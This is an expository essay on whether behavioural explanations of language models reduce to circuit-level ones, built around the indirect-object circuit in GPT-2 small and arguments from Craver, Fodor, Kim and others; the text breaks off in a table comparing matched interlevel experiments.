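# Non-reductive relations between levels of explanation in mechanistic interpretability

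## Circuits, behaviour and what a level is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. This is usually compared to working back from a compiled program to source code that a person can read. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who used it in 2020 to distinguish his work on image-recognition networks from methods that only highlight the pixels with the most influence on an output. Since 2021, much of the work has moved to language models.

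Mechanistic interpretability deals with two kinds of fact. Facts about behaviour concern what a network outputs across a stated range of inputs, including the probability it gives each possible output. Facts about circuits concern the internal parts and connections that researchers claim produce a given behaviour. Each kind gives only partial knowledge of the other, even when the record of behaviour is complete. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), opens with the observation that networks whose outputs match on every input may still compute them differently. Similarly, a circuit that researchers found on one family of sentences may not tell them how the network will behave on another.

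### What is inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at that position, so at any depth the vector is a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give it as:

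vector after layer n = starting vector of the token + outputs of all attention heads up to layer n + outputs of all MLPs up to layer n

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The research is feasible largely because this vector is a sum, so an experimenter can remove one head's term and see how the output changes. Later components receive the altered sum as input, so removing one term can affect every later layer.

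An attention head computes a "query" at each position and compares it with a "key" computed at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of information the head carries over from the key's position. Researchers say that the head "attends to" the positions with a large share. The weights that determine these computations stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that the network computes on a particular input are called its activations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

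A component here is any part that an experimenter can single out and change, such as a neuron, a head or a direction in activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the fact that a name has already occurred. The feature's vehicle is the internal item that carries it. Barez and colleagues, like much of the field, use "feature" for the vehicle itself. They usually look for it among directions in activation space, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

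To describe a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and pick out the subgraph they think is responsible for a behaviour. They test this hypothesis by changing a component, letting the rest of the network run, and looking at the output. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets the contribution to zero, which works poorly if later components depend on its usual value. Mean ablation instead replaces the contribution with its average over a set of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces a component's activation on one input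 with its activation on another. If the output then shifts towards what the second input would have produced, the component carries information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output.

### A circuit for one kind of sentence

The field's most popular worked example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The task, called indirect object identification, is to predict the recipient rather than the subject, whose name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences this logit difference averaged 3.56, which amounts to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right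 name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its probability averaged only 49%, since other continuations are also possible. The explanandum, the fact that the circuit has to explain, is therefore only that the right name gets a higher logit than the wrong one.

They searched backwards from the logits with a refinement of the interchange intervention that they called path patching. They replaced a head's activation with the one from a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the replacement directly affect only a chosen target, such as the logits or the queries of another head. They listed the heads whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference, then looked for the heads that influence those.

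The list came to 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. *Induction heads* supply the same signal indirectly. *Previous token heads* have copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend there. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) use this signal to alter the queries of the *name mover heads*, which then attend less to either "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the representations of various names straight through the heads' weights. The name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two *negative name mover heads* instead lower the score of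 the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, though this is speculation. The last class, *backup name mover heads*, takes over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled.

Wang and colleagues tested this account by running the circuit on its own. They mean-ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. This preserved the grammar but removed information about the duplicated name. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour on a stated measure. They measured it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) and F(C) are the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56.

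"The 26-head circuit" is shorthand for 26 heads plus everything in the network that is not a head. The experiments left the MLPs running throughout, and the model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit contains 18% of the heads but 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, so how small it is depends on which of these is counted.

A faithful circuit may still leave out components that the model uses. If a model ran two identical circuits in parallel and either was sufficient, one of them alone would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. The circuit and the full model should still agree when the same set of heads K is knocked out of both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. It was small when they picked K at random or removed a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst case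 found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, almost the size of the whole effect. They reported that their circuit had failed this test.

Wang and colleagues also tried to use the circuit to predict behaviour that the test sentences had not shown. If the network picks the recipient by detecting a duplicate, then repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model now ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, against 0.7% before and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. The prediction succeeded, but they concede that this is a modest result. Anyone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit, they note, and the S-inhibition heads responded to them in a way that the original analysis did not cover.

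Since that work in 2022, the task has become what *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit, calls the "most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature", and the replications have weakened the original result. Miller and colleagues compared the testing methods of seven studies, including the 2022 one, and found that no two used the same method. They argue that a faithfulness score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measure this effect for the 26 heads. On their normalised scale, faithfulness is 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 when the replacement activations come from a single three-name sentence. Under mean ablation, the circuit gave the full model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because the model errs on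 fewer than one sentence in a hundred, this failure barely affects the average. Using interchange interventions with a success threshold of 0.9, He and colleagues find that three heads suffice. The 2022 circuit is still a good description of how GPT-2 small gets these sentences right, but a weaker description of how the network handles them in general than it first seemed.

### Three senses of "level"

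People often call the circuit "lower-level" than the behaviour, but the term is ambiguous. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), lists about a dozen uses of "level" in science and philosophy. He proposes telling them apart by asking what kinds of item are being sorted, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. He thinks no single verdict on levels is possible because the answers vary so much between uses. Three uses matter most for circuits.

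The first comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which to analyse any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) adopts them. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and processes that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers what physically realises them. In the example, the problem is to predict the next word of a text, and in ordinary text the other person's name usually comes next. The heads implement an algorithm that Wang and colleagues state as follows: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

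An analysis at one of these levels can predict behaviour without drawing on the others. Ku and colleagues describe researchers who used only the training objective, without examining the network's internals, to predict that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency should not matter. GPT-4, by now an old model, showed a gap of this kind. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

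It is unclear which of Marr's levels a circuit belongs to. Ku and colleagues put circuits and activation patching at the implementation level, next to the study of neural circuits in brains. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) likewise says that mechanistic interpretability is strongest at the implementation level, and adds that it meets the study of prompts at the algorithmic level. But Marr's implementation level concerned hardware, and an attention head is not hardware. GPT-2 small has the same weights and, apart from rounding, the same activations whether it runs on a laptop's processor or a graphics chip in a data centre. If the chip is the implementation, the trained network is an algorithm and the circuit belongs at the algorithmic level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learn addition on a clock face,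 where sums wrap round. The circuits differ between networks, but the paper identifies one scheme common to all of them and places this "abstract algorithm" a level higher still, as a solution at Marr's *computational* level.

Marr's levels are useful for identifying which question an explanation answers, but the boundaries between them are unclear when applied to language models. His scheme does not fix where one level ends and the next begins, and it does not make explanations at one level better than those at another. It also does not justify concluding that one level emerges from another or reduces to it.

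The second sense, which Craver defends under the name "levels of mechanisms", concerns parts and wholes. The items are things together with what they do, and one item is lower than another when it is a working part of it. A name mover's copying of "Mary" is lower than GPT-2's completing of the sentence because the copying is part of the completing. This differs in kind from Marr's scheme, which describes the same system in three ways, because a head is a part of GPT-2 and not a description of the whole. Craver gives no criterion for when two items are on the same level, only for when they are *not* on different ones, which makes such levels local to a mechanism. Neither the S-inhibition heads nor the name movers contain the other, so they are not on different levels of this mechanism. Craver's account doesn't answer whether a name mover is on the same level as some neuron in an image classifier,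 and it doesn't need to.

A circuit's level in this scheme depends on which mechanism the researcher is studying. Induction heads and previous token heads form a circuit that continues repeated sequences, so after A, B, C, A, B it predicts C. For that behaviour, the pair is the whole mechanism. In the indirect-object circuit, the same kind of pair is one of several parts, and its output serves as a pointer to an earlier position in the sentence, a different function from the one researchers first described.

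The third sense is abstraction, which means describing the same system with fewer, coarser variables. The example sentence has 14 tokens, and each of the 144 heads computes 64 numbers at each token, which makes about 129,000 numbers, not counting the MLPs. The three-step algorithm replaces them with a handful of variables: which names occur, which name is the duplicate, and what the answer is. This involves no change in size and no move from part to whole. A variable such as "which name is the duplicate" need not be a component at all, since it may be encoded across several heads. There is also no fixed number of levels of abstraction. A circuit of whole heads is more abstract than a description in neurons and weights, but much more detailed than the three steps. Wang and colleagues note that they used heads as the nodes of their circuit, while earlier work on circuits used features.

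A coarse description can fit a network's outputs and still misdescribe its internal computation. "Drop the duplicated name" suggests that the network passes along the name, "John". When Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads transmit, they found two signals, one for the name and one for the position of its first occurrence, and the position had the larger effect. The difference was greater earlier in the circuit. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering the names and keeping the positions caused less than 8%. At that stage, the position of the first mention is the better variable. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the general ambition as finding coarser causal models that are faithful simplifications of the network's true one. Here, the name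 and the position lead to the same answer on every ordinary test sentence, so it took interventions to show which simplification was faithful.

In all three senses, behaviour is usually the upper level and the circuit the lower. Behaviour supervenes on what is inside the network, meaning that two networks cannot differ in their outputs without some internal difference. None of the three senses implies the stronger claim that the upper level reduces to the lower, so that its explanations could be derived from lower-level ones or replaced by them without loss.

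## What it would take to reduce behaviour to circuits

"Reduction" covers several claims, and one can accept one of them and reject the others. In the classic version, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel set out in 1961, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's. Because the two theories usually use different terms, the derivation also needs bridge laws to connect them. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* gives an example from the kitchen. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. The reduction to chemistry identifies baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. The cooks' law follows from these identities together with a little about valences.

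On a non-reductive view, in Nagel's sense, laws about behaviour do not follow from laws about components, either because no suitable bridge laws exist or because the derivation fails. Alignment maps, which match activations to values of a higher-level variable, could serve as bridge laws for networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concedes that low-level explanations of a network may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, though it calls this limit surmountable. It compares the problem to thermodynamics, whose laws physicists do not in general know how to derive from particle physics.

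A stronger claim is that the higher-level kind is identical to a lower-level kind, as water is to H₂O. Philosophers call this type identity. Token identity is the weaker claim that each instance of the higher-level kind is identical to some lower-level event, though these events may be of very different sorts. ("Token" here means a single instance, not a piece of text.) Most non-reductive positions deny type identity and keep token identity. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, doubt even token identity. If players lose a plastic rook halfway through a chess game, they can carry on with a Fig Newton in its place, so it can remain the same rook even though the matter has changed. They prefer to say that the organised parts "exhaustively constitute" the activity of the whole, with nothing left to add.

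The last kind of reduction concerns explanations. Weiskopf, in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, calls it methodological reductionism, the view that psychological explanations are stopgaps that neuroscience will eventually replace. One can reject this view just by holding that scientists cannot, or need not, give up the higher-level explanations entirely. Someone could think that GPT-2 small's completions are nothing but the operation of its attention heads and MLPs, and still think that no list of activations could replace the explanation "it outputs the name that occurs once".

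### The simple argument

For networks, this kind of replacement can look inevitable. The argument is short:

1. A network's weights and its input fix its output.
2. What fixes a fact explains it.
3. So the weights and the input explain all of the network's behaviour, and the higher-level explanations are dispensable.

Premise 1 is true. Philosophers usually have to argue that one level supervenes on another, but anyone can check this for a deterministic network by running it twice. Sampling complicates this slightly, because when a language model picks its next token at random, the weights and the input fix the probabilities but not the token. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (Zhang, 2026) calls this relation stochastic supervenience and writes it as a map Φ: B → Δ(A), which takes each lower-level state in B to a probability distribution over the higher-level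 states in A. Ordinary supervenience is the special case in which each distribution gives one state a probability of 1. On a real computer, the random choice comes from a number generator with its own starting value. If that value counts as part of the lower level, the lower level fixes the token too.

The argument goes wrong at premise 2. In an example that Povich and Craver take from Carl Hempel, the conjunction of Boyle's law of gases and Kepler's laws of planetary motion entails Boyle's law but doesn't explain it.

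Hilary Putnam's example from 1975 is less artificial. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter, and a cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could explain this by computing every possible trajectory from the position and velocity of each particle in the peg and the board, and finding that none takes the peg through the round hole. Or one could say that both objects are rigid and that the peg's face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for a one-inch round hole. Putnam thought the particle calculation was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it buries the relevant facts under irrelevant ones. The geometric explanation also covers every other rigid peg of that size and shape, whatever it is made of.

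The reductionist's argument fails because its conclusion is about *all* behaviour, which includes general facts, and the trajectories of one peg do not explain why every peg of that shape gets stuck. A reductionist can fairly reply that the calculation explains why this particular peg got stuck, even if it is too long for anyone to read, and that rigidity, which the geometrical answer takes for granted, has a microphysical explanation, but neither point explains the general fact.

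Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality (1992) makes Putnam's complaint more exact. It says that a cited cause should be specific enough to account for the effect, and no more specific than that. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red and someone shows it a scarlet target. "It pecked because the target was red" is a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet", though both are true. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a listener, Bob, who does not know which colours make the bird peck. Scarlet might be the only one, or crimson, a third colour or both might also work. Bob can learn from the "red" explanation, but not from the "scarlet" one, that crimson would also have worked. Some philosophers read Yablo as describing what causation is. The paper follows James Woodward in reading him as setting a standard for causal explanations, which is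 enough to cast doubt on premise 2.

A complete list of activations is too specific in the same way as "scarlet", but far more so. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in almost every test sentence, while its activations varied from one sentence to the next, so one sentence's activations include far more detail than the preference depends on. But proportionality does not always favour the higher level. "Red" would be too coarse if the pigeon pecked only at scarlet. "Drop the duplicated name" is too coarse because it leaves out the position signal, which had the larger effect inside GPT-2 small.

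### Fodor's argument from multiple realisation

Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that sciences such as psychology and economics do not reduce to physics in Nagel's way, because relevantly different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. This is called multiple realisation, and his best-known example is money. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, applies to shells, banknotes and cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically.

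1. To reduce a science to physics, one needs a bridge law for each of its kinds that links it to a single physical kind.
2. The special sciences (those other than fundamental physics) have kinds, such as money, whose instances share no physical kind.
3. For such a kind, the physical side of the bridge law could only be a list: shells, or printed paper, or signed paper, and so on.
4. A list like this is not a kind that appears in the laws of physics.
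5. So the bridge statement is not a law, and the reduction fails.

Fodor still accepted that every event that falls under a law of economics, such as a monetary exchange, is also a physical event. He called this view token physicalism, as Elffers recounts in *Linguistics as a "special science"*. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates two theses that are often conflated: that physics can explain every single occurrence that the special sciences can explain, and that physics can explain every higher-level law. Sober criticises the multiple realizability argument as a case against either thesis, but as set out here it bears only on the one about laws, so it doesn't challenge a reductionist who wants to explain only single outputs of a network.

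William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that the argument compares a coarse description of the phenomenon with a fine description of the mechanism. As Povich and Craver present the objection, many mechanisms can produce an action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, if the pulse is described abstractly enough. Once the description includes everything that excites, inhibits or modulates the pulse, perhaps only one mechanism fits. Type identity therefore looks more promising when the two descriptions are equally detailed.

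This objection has a limit for networks. The finest description of a network's behaviour is the complete record of its outputs on every input, and two networks may produce the same outputs on every input while computing them differently. The match can then be restored only by describing the circuits more coarsely, as researchers did when they identified one abstract scheme behind different circuits for clock addition. But this matches the behaviour with something more abstract than a circuit.

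A more serious difficulty is that if the instances of a kind have nothing relevant in common, it is unclear why any of the laws Fodor wanted to protect should hold for all of them. Millikan argues that if psychology's terms name multiply realised functional properties, then humans, apes, Martians and robots each need a separate science. Fodor's defenders have to explain why such different things behave alike. For networks trained on the same text, the reason is that training adjusts each network until its outputs fit the text, with little direct pressure on how it produces them. This explains why the networks behave alike on ordinary text, but gives much less reason to expect agreement on inputs unlike anything in training.

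### Kim's exclusion argument

Zhang points out that even if Fodor is right, he has shown only that the higher-level *classifications* do not reduce. They may still contribute nothing to an explanation. Jaegwon Kim argued that mental states can't cause anything physical unless they are identical to physical states. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) restates the version of this argument in Kim's 2005 book. Let M be a mental state, P the physical state it depends on, and P* a later physical event that M supposedly causes.

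1. M supervenes on P.
2. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and P is sufficient for P*.
3. An effect with a sufficient physical cause does not also have a separate mental cause, unless such effects systematically have two full causes each.
4. They do not.
5. So M causes P* only if M is identical to P.
6. What people think and feel does make a difference to physical events. So mental states reduce to physical ones.

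The same reasoning applies to networks. Let M be "the network has registered that John is a duplicate" and let P be the activations that carry this information. Premise 2 is even easier to accept here, because the weights and earlier activations determine the later ones by arithmetic.

Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, notes that Fodor, in replying to Kim, used "autonomy" sometimes to mean a limit on what scientists can know or derive and sometimes to mean a feature of the laws themselves. Limits on knowledge do not answer Kim, whose argument is about causation.

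One reply that does address causes appeals to difference-making. When a nerve cell fires, it releases neurotransmitter. Povich and Craver ask whether the release depends on the action potential or on the exact arrangement of ions and channels that constitutes it on that occasion. Change the arrangement while keeping the voltage the same, and the release does not change. If a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect, the action potential is the cause and the fine detail is not. (Woodward's term for the status of such detail, once the higher-level variable is fixed, is conditional irrelevance.)

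Kim thought this notion of causation was too thin. As Zhang retells his example, Xanthippe would not have become a widow if her husband Socrates had not died, but no causal process runs from his death to her widowhood. Given the marriage, his death makes her a widow. A higher-level state could make a difference in the same way while its physical base produces all the effects. The difference-making reply therefore works only for those who already reject the idea that causing means producing. This disagreement is about causation in general, so no experiment on a network will settle it.

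Zhang's own reply grants that all the producing happens at the lower level. It asks instead what would make a higher-level *explanation* redundant, and answers that the lower-level account would have to replace it without loss. The special sciences often explain distributions, such as error rates or wages, and not single events. Let X be a higher-level condition, Y an outcome, and μₓ the distribution that Y would have if X took the value x. Then Y shows distributional counterfactual dependence on X if μₓ differs for at least two values of X. For this to explain anything, the difference must show up in the feature T that the question is about, such as an average or an error rate. It must also be stable across the background conditions C* that the question presupposes. In its strictest form, the requirement is:

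T(μ for x₁ under c) ≠ T(μ for x₂ under c), for every c in C*

A lower-level account replaces such an explanation only if it preserves what is being explained and the contrast case, the feature T, the range C*, and the grain, meaning which differences count. Researchers must also be able to specify the account without relying on the distribution it is supposed to explain.

Zhang imagines an experiment in which people choose between two answers under low or high mental load. The finding to be explained is that high load leads to more slow errors on both easy and hard stimuli. In one neural model, a signal either gets through and gives a fast, correct answer, or fails and leads to a slow guess that is wrong half the time. On easy stimuli, the signal gets through with probability 0.8 under low load and 0.6 under high load, so the probability of a slow error rises from 0.1 to 0.2. On hard stimuli,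 the signal's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the probability of a slow error rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If independent evidence supports the signal's probabilities and the rule linking signals to responses, the model replaces the explanation in terms of load without loss.

In a rival model, errors arise when the brain reads out an answer quickly, and slow responses leave time for correction. This model matches the other's error rate and share of fast responses in every condition, but it never produces a slow error. For easy stimuli under low load, the two compare as follows:

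| Outcome | Signal model | Readout model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and correct | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fast and wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Slow and correct | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Slow and wrong | 0.1 | 0 |
| All errors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All fast responses | 0.8 | 0.8 |

This is a good but modest reply to Kim. It leaves the higher level without causal powers of its own, and the lower-level explanation prevails whenever a model passes the test, as the signal model does. It also makes autonomy relative to a question, so a reductionist may object that higher-level explanations remain in use only because people keep asking higher-level questions. Zhang answers that the question and the standards of the science fix T and the grain, so nobody can choose them afterwards to get a convenient result. A lower-level account may also preserve the grain without keeping the higher-level vocabulary.

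The 26-head circuit for indirect objects fails this test if the behaviour to be explained includes the model's mistakes. It keeps most of the average logit difference but seldom gives the same wrong answers as the full model. Like the readout model, it roughly matches a summary figure without reproducing the underlying pattern. Independence is also a problem, because Wang and colleagues selected the heads by their effect on the logit difference, which the circuit is supposed to explain. Their separate check that the name movers' weights copy names is more independent evidence.

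### Is a mechanistic explanation already a reduction?

Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* reports rough agreement that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon. Circuits fit this definition. If every mechanistic explanation is a reduction, then interpretability researchers are reductionists, even if they don't intend to be.

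In *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations*, Bechtel (2007) argues that mechanistic explanations are only partly reductionist. They are reductionist in that they appeal to parts and what those parts do. But the parts produce the phenomenon only when organised in a certain way, and scientists cannot derive this organisation from knowledge of the parts alone. They have to discover it, along with the environment in which the mechanism operates. Higher-level sciences typically have the tools to discover both, so their work remains autonomous.

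The part of this argument about connections is weaker for neural networks, because interpretability researchers can start with every weight in a file, whereas neuroscientists have to find out how neurons are connected. Researchers can still have all the weights without understanding how the parts work together, even if a reductionist who counts connections as lower-level facts will say that nothing is left to discover at a higher level. Wang and colleagues had all of GPT-2 small's weights and needed interventions to learn that its induction heads were passing on a position. Bechtel's point about the environment still applies, because the weights don't determine which inputs people will give the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that, by studying behaviour, researchers find new phenomena and catalogue the aspects that need explaining.

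Povich and Craver concede less to the higher level. They agree that wholes can do things their parts cannot. Two stacked toothpicks, for example, can catapult a raisin, though neither can do it alone. But the *organised* parts are enough to produce the behaviour of the whole. A mousetrap has fired once its trigger has gone down, its catch has slid and its bar has completed its arc. The higher level is still causally relevant, as in the nerve cell, but the questions about identity and causal powers remain open. De Vivo's *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation* cites a 2011 paper in which Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini even claim that functional analyses in psychology lack explanatory autonomy from neuroscience.

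Couch, in *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* (2023), defends the non-reductive side more firmly. He denies that mechanisms can be reduced by type identity, by skipping straight to the lowest level, or by breaking the whole into parts that scientists can study separately. An ion channel, for instance, opens and closes at rates that depend on ion concentrations elsewhere in the cell. Much of his case depends on counting organisation as a higher-level property. He does not object to a weaker notion of reduction, on which explaining a whole by its components is enough. Circuits reduce behaviour in that sense when they explain it.

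*The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* (Molina Marchese, 2026) takes the opposing view that mechanists are committed to type identity. They break a phenomenon down, locate the parts responsible and put the account back together. This works only if the parts are stable, recurring types. Once mechanists have found the right type of mechanism, Molina Marchese says, they regard it as the phenomenon itself, which makes the explanation a reduction. They could give up fixed types and treat their models as useful descriptions, but he thinks the results would no longer be mechanistic explanations. He is not a reductionist himself. He believes the mind is multiply realised and concludes that mechanistic explanations cannot replace psychological ones.

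The argument is weak where it moves from recurring parts to identity. Springs and catches are types, but someone can explain a mousetrap by them without thinking that catching mice *is* a spring and a catch. Povich and Craver avoid the identity claim by saying only that a particular organised activity constitutes a particular phenomenon. The charge of reductionism applies better to mechanists who require each element of a psychological model to match a distinct part of the brain. Weiskopf attributes this requirement to Piccinini and agrees that meeting it would be a reduction, but he and others doubt that researchers can always meet it. For example, psychologists distinguish memory for facts, for episodes and for one's own life, but brain imaging has linked retrieval of all three to a common network that includes the left hippocampus. Under a strict matching rule, that shared network would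 be a reason to count them as a single kind of memory.

For circuits, the dispute affects what would count as a counterexample. A single network that does the task with other parts would refute the claim that indirect object identification *is* the 26 heads, but not the weaker claim that those heads constitute the behaviour in GPT-2 small. Researchers usually make the weaker claim about whole circuits. But "induction head" and "name mover" name types of component, which researchers also look for in other models. The more they rely on such types to generalise from one network to others, the more they need the types to recur, and the closer they come to the commitment that Molina Marchese describes.

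## How a component's activity is part of a behaviour

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, but Wang and colleagues put only 26 of them in the circuit for identifying indirect objects. Those 26 are supposed to have *constitutive relevance*, which the others lack. A part's activity is constitutively relevant to an activity of the whole when it belongs to the mechanism for that activity. Many philosophers deny that a part can cause the activity of the whole it belongs to. If they are right, the relevant heads can't be the ones that cause the behaviour, even though ablation experiments look like ordinary tests of cause and effect.

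### Why a part does not cause the whole

A component's activity does not cause the behaviour it is part of. The usual reason given is that a cause and its effect have to be separate events. In David Lewis's example, speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half. Likewise, when GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary", a name mover head's copying of the name cannot cause the whole process from prompt to output, because the copying is a stage of that process. The copying does cause the network's output, the high logit for "Mary", which comes afterwards and does not include the copying.

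Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, add a problem about timing. If the part and the whole act on each other at the same moment, each action depends on the other having already happened. Supposing that the influence takes time avoids this circle, but the relation still runs both ways, and causation usually doesn't. Spots on the skin, for example, don't produce the virus that caused them. Craver and Bechtel grant that these arguments aren't decisive, because someone could always use the word "cause" more broadly. But doing so invites mistakes like one that Patricia Churchland found in a Betty Crocker cookbook, which says that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food and that these then rub together and generate heat, when the faster motion is itself the heat.

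Craver and Bechtel don't object to saying that a heart attack killed the general. They analyse such claims as combining ordinary causation within a level with constitution between levels, and call the result a "mechanistically mediated effect". The heart stops, oxygen no longer reaches the other organs, and they stop too, which is all causation among parts. The stopping of the organs constitutes the general's death rather than causing it as a separate event.

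The same analysis applies to claims that a whole behaviour affects its components. When Hal starts a tennis match, his cells begin to use more glucose. Starting to play consists partly of nerve signals to his muscles, and these signals, rather than the match as a whole, cause the muscle cells to burn fuel faster. The claim "Doing the task makes the name movers attend to 'Mary'" can be explained in the same way. The S-inhibition heads send their signal as part of doing the task, and this signal alters the name movers' queries.

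### Mutual manipulability

If constitution is not causation, researchers need some other test for it. Craver proposed one in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Let S be the whole and ψ its activity, and let X be a smaller thing whose activity is φ. As Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the criterion, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if:

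1. X is part of S;
2. in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
3. in those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Craver also counts a component as irrelevant if neither condition 2 nor condition 3 holds. If only one holds, its relevance is undecided.

Conditions 2 and 3 prevent different mistakes. A person whose heart has stopped can't complete half-written words, but the heart is only a background condition for that task. It fails condition 3 because giving someone the task barely changes their heartbeat. Blood flow in the brain does change when someone performs a mental task, but it fails condition 2 because they can still perform the task when the increase is prevented.

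Both conditions apply to networks. To test condition 2, an experimenter ablates a head and observes the effect on the behaviour. The name movers passed this test in Wang and colleagues' path-patching experiments. To test condition 3, the experimenter presents the task and records the head's activity. On the test sentences, the name movers gave the recipient's name 59% of their attention on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). Strictly, condition 3 also requires a comparison with text that doesn't pose the task, because a head that did the same thing on all text would not be responding to the task.

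### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Craver required the changes in conditions 2 and 3 to come from ideal interventions, a notion he took from James Woodward. An ideal intervention changes one variable to test its effect on a second, and it may affect the second only through the first. If it also acted by another route, the experimenter could not tell which route produced the effect.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that condition 3 then asks for the impossible. The activity of the whole supervenes on the activities of its parts, so nobody can change the first without changing at least one of the second. They considered three ways to describe an intervention on the whole:

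- It changes the whole, which then changes the part.
- It changes the part, which then changes the whole.
- It changes both, along separate routes.

The first two require causation between levels. Woodward's definition rules out the third. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it changes several variables at once. A drug with side effects is also fat-handed, but a chemist might find a drug without them, whereas no intervention on a whole can leave all its parts unchanged. Anyone who changes how GPT-2 small completes a sentence, whether by editing the prompt or the weights, also changes some activations.

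Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, explains apparent causation between levels as the result of fat-handed interventions. Craver, Glennan and Povich also accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but they deny that experimenters ever try. For example, to study how the worm *C. elegans* backs away from a touch, a biologist taps it on the head and records a neuron. The tap is the input to the process, and the retreat is its output. Neither contains the neuron's firing, so the problem of overlap does not arise.

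They therefore replace mutual manipulability with *matched interlevel experiments*. Three results are together sufficient for constitutive relevance if they meet a matching condition. The GPT-2 small results below are the ones that would count in favour of a name mover.

| Experiment | Result in the worm | Result in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part and give the input | With the neuron disabled, a tap no longer makes the worm back away | With the head ablated, the logit difference falls |
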